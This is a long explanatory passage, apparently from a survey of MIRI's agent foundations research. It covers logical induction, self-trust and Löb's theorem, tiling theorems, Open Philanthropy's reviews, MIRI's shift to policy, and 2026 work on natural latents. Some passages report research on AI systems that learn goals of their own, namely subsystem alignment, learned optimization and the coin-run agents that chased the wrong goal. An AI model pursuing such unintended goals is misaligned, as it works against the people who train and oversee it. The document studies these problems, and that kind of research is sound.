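3. *Combine all the traders into one.* List every polynomial-time trader and bring in one more each day. Include a copy of the *k*th trader for every budget *b* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiply that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Added together, the losses of all the copies can never exceed $2. If any one trader could gain without limit, the combined trader could too.

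The program sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain at most $1 in total. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is their main evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would make unlimited profits if the property in question failed.

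Prices converge, for instance, because otherwise a trader could keep buying a sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The final prices are also consistent. Theorems end up at $1, refutable sentences at $0, and sentences the axioms leave undecided strictly in between.

This consistency arrives only in the limit because a program that could calculate fully consistent probabilities for arithmetic could also separate all the provable sentences from all the refutable ones, which no program can do. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. They find that the most natural weaker requirement, based on what is provable, allows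 probabilities that arithmetic can define but no program can compute. A logical inductor stays within these limits because its daily prices are computable but the consistent probabilities they approach are not.

#### Learning ahead of the proofs

Logical inductors differ from earlier methods in how soon their prices become reasonable. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though PA cannot prove this as a general law. Running the program on any single input proves the claim for that input, but this may take an enormous time. The price on day *n* of "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" nevertheless approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the program runs. If the price kept dropping below, say, 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H.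 Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

The market's prices also eventually reflect relationships between statements. For example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to $1 even when nobody can predict the output.

Logical inductors are well calibrated, with a qualification. Among claims priced near 80 cents, the share that is true approaches 80 percent if it converges, but it may not converge. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a distant digit of pi decides whether a whole block is true or false. A price of 50 cents is right for each claim, yet after a long block of true ones, far more than half of the claims so far are true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share of true claims keeps returning to about the value that matches the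 price.

Logical inductors can also learn from data. If a language contains symbols that the axioms don't constrain, these can stand for the bits of an incoming data stream. In the limit, the probability that the inductor assigns to any string of bits is then at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff induction gives it.

#### Self-knowledge

Sentences of arithmetic can describe programs, so they can describe the market's own prices. A logical inductor learns to price such sentences accurately. It also handles paradoxical ones, such as "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents". The price of that sentence approaches 80 cents as *n* grows, and it ends up so close that no polynomial-time trader can reliably profit by guessing which side it will fall on.

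### Trust in future beliefs and the Löbian obstacle

A logical inductor's price for a claim today comes to match the price it expects to set later, so it doesn't predict that the price will rise or fall. Garrabrant and colleagues call a stronger theorem self-trust. Roughly, given that the inductor will later consider S more than 95 percent likely, it considers S at least 95 percent likely now. This holds even if the current price of S is low.

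Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving the corresponding statement about proof, that whatever it proves is true. It doesn't rule out the inductor's self-trust, because that trust is only approximate. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when the inductor's later probability for it is below 50 percent. Given that the later probability is exactly 50 percent, the sentence is false, and the inductor correctly gives it a probability near zero, so a theorem that required trust at exact thresholds would be false. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, the inductor gives the sentence a probability of about 50 percent.

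A logical inductor comes to trust PA in a similarly limited way. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function *f* and large enough *n*, the inductor assigns a probability close to 1 by day *n* that PA has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols. But the price of "PA is consistent" stays below $1 even in the limit.

Logical induction shows that a reasoner can trust its own future judgment in general terms, without working out in advance what it will conclude. This resolves a question still open in 2015 by showing that not every reasonable treatment of logical uncertainty inherits the Löbian obstacle. The result is not enough for a self-modifying AI, however. The theorem covers later prices from the same market, whereas an AI that builds a replacement has to judge a different program. It also concerns beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still pursue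 the wrong goal. Finally, it holds only in the limit, so it is little help to an AI that has to decide before then whether to switch its successor on.

### Limits and later work

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds prices by brute-force search and must eventually account for every possible trader. The bounds on how long its guarantees take to apply are poor or nonexistent. The market would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to zero, because no finite number of bad days affects whether it meets the criterion.

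A related approach gives firmer bounds but needs a reflective oracle, which no computer has. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a stream of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no pattern that a program could describe. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this simple rule. Kusum compares a version that uses a reflective oracle with a hybrid that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd ones. The oracle makes the hybrid one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's total penalty for inaccurate forecasts, measured in bits, can exceed the hybrid's by at most the length of the rule's description plus a constant. The two make identical forecasts on odd bits, so the excess comes entirely from the even bits, and because it is finite the predictor must learn the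 rule.

#### From beliefs to decisions

The third limit Garrabrant and colleagues name is that their algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which questions deserve more thought. An agent could still consult the algorithm's prices, and Levine suggests using them to estimate how likely another program is to cooperate before any proof is available. Using the prices to choose between the agent's own actions is harder. Garrabrant later pointed out that an agent relying on a logical inductor can fail the five-and-ten problem, depending on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders. If early traders make taking the ten look bad, the agent never takes it, so those traders are never proved wrong.

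In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for conditions under which an agent has no reason to change its own future choices. Researchers say that a design with this stability "tiles", because it repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not turn this into a positive result about tiling. Demski and colleagues sketch several such results for updateless decision theory.

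The simplest case is an agent that picks its whole policy in one calculation, in a world where rewards depend only on outward behavior. Such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could choose from the start a policy that behaves as the modified agent would. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every choice in that one calculation and has no later decision to trust.

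Demski and colleagues' best theorem is about an agent that makes each choice separately. The agent does not know what it will choose later, only that it will use the same decision rule. Under five assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Two of the assumptions are very strong. The first is that each modification changes only one other choice. The second is that the agent's estimate of how good that choice will be is at least as high as it would be if the agent knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that it almost violates the requirement behind Vingean reflection, that trust should not depend on foreseeing what a successor will do.

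They think a realistic theorem will need something like logical induction, but logical induction does not yet fit with updateless decision theory, which relies on what an agent believed before it observed anything. For example, suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 on heads and pays the agent $100 on tails, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays.

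If the being uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent has to go back to what it believed before it thought about the digit, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If the early price of "heads" happened to be 99 percent, paying would seem to be worth 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −$8.90, and the agent would refuse for no good reason.

Another problem is that an updateless agent needs probabilities for the situations it might find itself in, including its own states of belief. On any given day, the algorithm has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that lists all those probabilities is too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed *Bayesian Logical Induction*, in unpublished work, which extends the probabilities to such long sentences so that each day's changes amount to ordinary Bayesian updates. Demski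 and colleagues conjecture that this, together with further conditions on how beliefs about short sentences carry over to long ones, would allow a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

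## Outside reviews, the end of MIRI's team and the field in 2026

In 2016, while MIRI's researchers were writing up logical induction, the foundation Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It instead made a single grant of $500,000 and published its reasons.

### The 2016 review

At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI submitted five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Two of the advisors reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. Seven computer science professors and a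 graduate student also reviewed the written work. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its bearing on safety.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if, within 20 years, deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest,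 tended to be the most optimistic advisor.

The exception was Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Fallenstein and Kumar made the theorem prover HOL4 accept the step from "S is provable" to "S". They got around Löb's theorem by assuming that there is an infinite set so large that HOL4's ordinary axioms cannot prove it exists. With an endless series of such assumptions, they extended the method to verifying systems that replace themselves.

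The sample was narrow because Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff and had left out the paper on the grain of truth problem, which MIRI had also submitted. No outside academic saw logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. The verdict on MIRI's productivity is therefore weak evidence about its strongest work. The doubt about deep learning is harder to dismiss, since it concerned the choice of problems and would also have applied to a better set of papers.

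MIRI had predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. One reader of MIRI's autumn fundraising post found it hard to believe that even experts would need so much help to see the value of the research. The reader bet Carl Shulman $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favorable, and lost.

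In that post, Soares also gave a more substantial answer for MIRI. He argued that only a small fraction of the possible designs for smarter-than-human AI could ever be aligned, and that machine learning as it stood was unlikely to lead to one of them. MIRI therefore wanted to supply ideas for better-understood kinds of AI before anyone built the first general system. On this view, the theory's limited use for deep learning was not a serious objection, because MIRI hoped developers would end up using something else. But the plan depended on developers switching, and they kept building on deep learning.

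Soares had also set a "very ambitious" target of producing a version of AIXI fully embedded in its world by 2020. MIRI did not reach it. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 come closer, but they still need a reflective oracle.

### Why the funding rose

Open Philanthropy gave the $500,000 partly because it distrusted its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the research, and MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when hardly anyone else did. The foundation also wanted more varied approaches, credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early, and thought MIRI's staff deserved some compensation for the time they spent on the review.

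In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, fifteen times as much as FLI's 2015 grant, which also ran for three years. Open Philanthropy said its main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, and Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

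Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left the foundation skeptical, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One anonymous review is weak evidence for the value of a whole agenda, but a funder willing to back long shots can reasonably act on it. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant was $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend usefully, and depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

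### From research to policy

MIRI had already begun to divide its effort. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight problems for systems resembling modern machine learning. They illustrated the first with a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to recognize brightness instead. The researchers wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under clouds, and ask for help. Other problems included limiting side effects and designing systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough, which is the purpose of Taylor's quantilizer. The new agenda shared some problems with the old one, including corrigibility,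 but left out the general theory of reasoning and decision.

In 2017 MIRI started looking for software engineers to try out new ideas in code, while work on agent foundations continued. From then on, MIRI kept much of its research private out of concern that publishing it could speed up dangerous AI. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, according to MIRI (2024). That December, Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

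Meanwhile, Demski and Garrabrant had restated the older problems for a wider audience in *Embedded Agency* (2018). They contrast a player of a video game, who sits outside the game and touches it only through a screen and a controller, with an agent that lives inside the world it acts on. Four difficulties face the second agent:

- It has no clean boundary across which it sends actions, so it is unclear what "choosing differently" would mean. This is the problem of decision theory.
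- It is smaller than its world and cannot hold a complete model of it.
- It can change itself or build successors, and has to make sure that they pursue its goals.
- It consists of parts, and these may work against one another.

The first three cover most of the 2014 agenda. The fourth, which Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment, was a new heading. An agent that searches for a program to help it with some task may find one that pursues a goal of its own. Training a neural network is also such a search, so the problem applies directly to modern AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote with Evan Hubinger and others, develops that case in detail.

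In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research could advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. They had become somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, because politicians and the public had responded better to their warnings in 2023 than they had expected. The choice to focus on communications was surprising, because Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 that the way MIRI communicated made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities because she thought research was the organization's greater advantage in the medium and long term. She wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to help regulators.

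The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, but decided to part ways. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had raised a different concern, doubting that the answers would be useful.

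One reader objected that a halt to AI development is valuable because it gives people time to solve problems like these, so an organization calling for a halt should want to support the research. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but was glad that the work existed. The objection still has force, because a halt would remove the shortage of time that MIRI gave as its reason for ending the team. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready for a period when AI could assist with it. After talking to the team, this reader decided that the team would be better off in an institution that believed in its work.

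According to Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), much of Demski's research time that year had gone into discussions about the team's future, and then into job and grant applications. Demski had no funding yet and asked readers for monthly donations. One reader pointed out that a salary would take hundreds of supporters at the highest level. Demski planned to go on studying when agents can trust their successors, and when people can justifiably trust an AI. Demski also wanted to work in the open after a discouraging experience of secrecy at MIRI, where it had never been clear how a secret breakthrough would do any good. Demski thought secret research was considerably slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets.

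### People and money in 2026

MIRI now has much more money than when it employed the team that wrote *Logical Induction*. It raised $3.4 million in a December 2025 fundraiser, then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also backed Open Philanthropy (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). Most of its work is now on policy and communications, and its recent output includes a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI, updated in October 2026, and a channel for AI news and analysis. It still supports what it calls "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

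Agent foundations is now the work of individuals and small groups. Many of them post to the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* index gives a good idea of who is active. Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft on approximate prediction was among the five results reviewed in 2016, released three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026. Cole Wyeth studies AIXI and its relevance to safety, and a group called AIXI Labs was announced in July. Alex Altair runs the Dovetail fellowship. In September, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began a series on where to go after logical induction.

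An organization called Iliad runs the field's main meetings. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day conference with about 35 places at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in its series. The program included decision theory, logical induction and causality. Iliad planned a broader conference on mathematics for alignment in Berkeley that August, for 150 to 200 people, with free tickets and help with travel costs. It also set up a three-month fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment, to start that autumn.

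Levine's survey, published in September 2026, is meant to bring more mathematicians into the field. It covers problems that descend from MIRI's agenda alongside problems about trained networks, so its references range from Löb's 1955 paper to recent work on shaping the character of AI assistants. Someone who entered the field through the survey would see agent foundations as one part of a larger mathematical subject, a less prominent place than MIRI gave it in 2015.

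### Finding a goal's concepts in a world-model

Some of the newest theory returns to ontology identification, the problem of finding diamonds in a world-model built from other concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when one agent's concepts must also appear in another agent's model. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain their observations with different hidden variables, or "latents".

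Suppose a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 percent of the time, and two people each flip it a thousand times and record the results. Anyone who knows the coin's bias learns nothing about one record by reading the other. Either record alone is also almost certainly enough to tell which bias the coin has. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable, such as the coin's bias, natural when it has both properties.

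Now suppose that a second agent uses some other latents, M, which also explain everything the two records have in common. Then anyone who knows M can work out the natural latent, N. If the properties hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. Each record determines N, so there are two ways to calculate N, one from each record.
2. Given M, the records are independent, so the two calculated values are independent as well.
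3. The two values are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So once M is fixed, N is fixed too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of the theorem for properties that hold only approximately. In a diamond, two distant pieces of the crystal serve as the two records. The arrangement of the carbon atoms can be worked out from either piece, and it explains what the pieces have in common. So even an AI with very unfamiliar concepts should have the information about the arrangement somewhere in its model. But the theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would presumably predict many things that people cannot. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, not how to find one inside a large neural network.

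Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation treats concepts as a way to file information. In a simple example, there are three independent random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two questions, one requiring *a* and *b* and the other requiring *b* and *c*. The best system files *a* under the first question, *c* under the second and *b* under both. Answering either question then means reading two bits, and answering both means reading three, the fewest possible in each case. Filing all three bits under both questions would mean reading three bits to answer either one.

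Eisenstat proves that any two systems close enough to this ideal must keep nearly the same information in corresponding places. If people and an AI both organized their knowledge efficiently, their concepts would roughly match. But real knowledge rarely divides as neatly as three independent bits, and some sets of questions allow no perfect system. Eisenstat was still publishing research directions for the theory in July 2026.

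Both theories assume that an agent has a world-model to search. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind have proved that capable agents must have one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), written with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, shows how to recover an agent's world-model from its behavior alone.

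An agent might be told to pull a lever 100 times, where each pull has a 70 percent chance of opening a door. The agent must commit with its first move to one of two goals: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. A capable agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 50 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 90. It switches when *k* is close to 70, which reveals the probability it is in effect relying on. This estimate gets better as the agent becomes more capable and the goals take more steps. An agent that pursues only one-step goals need not have a model of such probabilities.

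This is one of the few theorems about agents that cover trained networks, because it applies however the agent became capable. It does not show how to identify the diamonds, however. It assumes a fully observable environment with finitely many states, and whoever sets the goals must already know how to describe those states.

### The dispute over relevance

Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) defends research that studies a real phenomenon, agents, with almost entirely mathematical methods, and so is not quite mathematics or science. Altair argues that this is possible because agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers can study it without experimenting on any particular system. However, nobody is sure yet which mathematical objects are the right ones to use.

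One reader compared this to string theory, where critics accuse researchers of choosing a subject that experiments cannot reach. The reader asked for testable predictions about existing AI systems and saw the lack of any as a reason to doubt that the idealized models matter. Altair replied that the goal was a theory that could make such predictions. That goal is reasonable, but in stating it Altair conceded that the predictions are still to come. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a related complaint at a meeting in March 2026, that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from empirical work, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*.

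Defenders can point out that some of the problems have since appeared in trained systems. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agents had kept their skills but learned a different goal from the intended one, a failure much like those described in earlier work on subsystem alignment. This supports the claim that MIRI's researchers recognized important problems early. It supports their methods less strongly, since Langosco and colleagues found the failure through experiments, without a theory of logical uncertainty.

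Another defense is that AI could soon do much of the remaining research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that even a very incomplete agenda is useful because people can later give it to AIs capable of doing the research. Without an agenda, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. This fits the 2014 agenda's argument that people must understand a task before they delegate it. It also weakens MIRI's reason for giving up on the work, since a problem that would take people decades might take much less time with AI's help.

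AI systems have begun to contribute to the field, and wrote most of the Lean proof of Critch's cooperation theorem. In October 2026, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a LessWrong post about agents that end up in bad equilibria with their future selves, credited "substantial AI assistance" for its mathematics.

Progress on the concepts is less clear. In a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a researcher who works with Lorell reported that they tried to pass work to language models about once a day. The researcher found that the models were good at finding known results and could sometimes combine a few into a proof, but were "almost always useless" for anything new. According to a later reply, the newer Fable and Sol models were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but there was no verdict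 yet on new theory.

AI's mathematical abilities have grown quickly since that discussion began, so the discussion's verdict may already be out of date. But a proof of a stated theorem is also easier to check than a proposed definition. Critch had stated the cooperation theorem precisely before the AI agents started, and Lean could confirm every step of their proof. Researchers would still have to judge whether a proposed definition of a logical counterfactual is the right one, because no program can confirm that.
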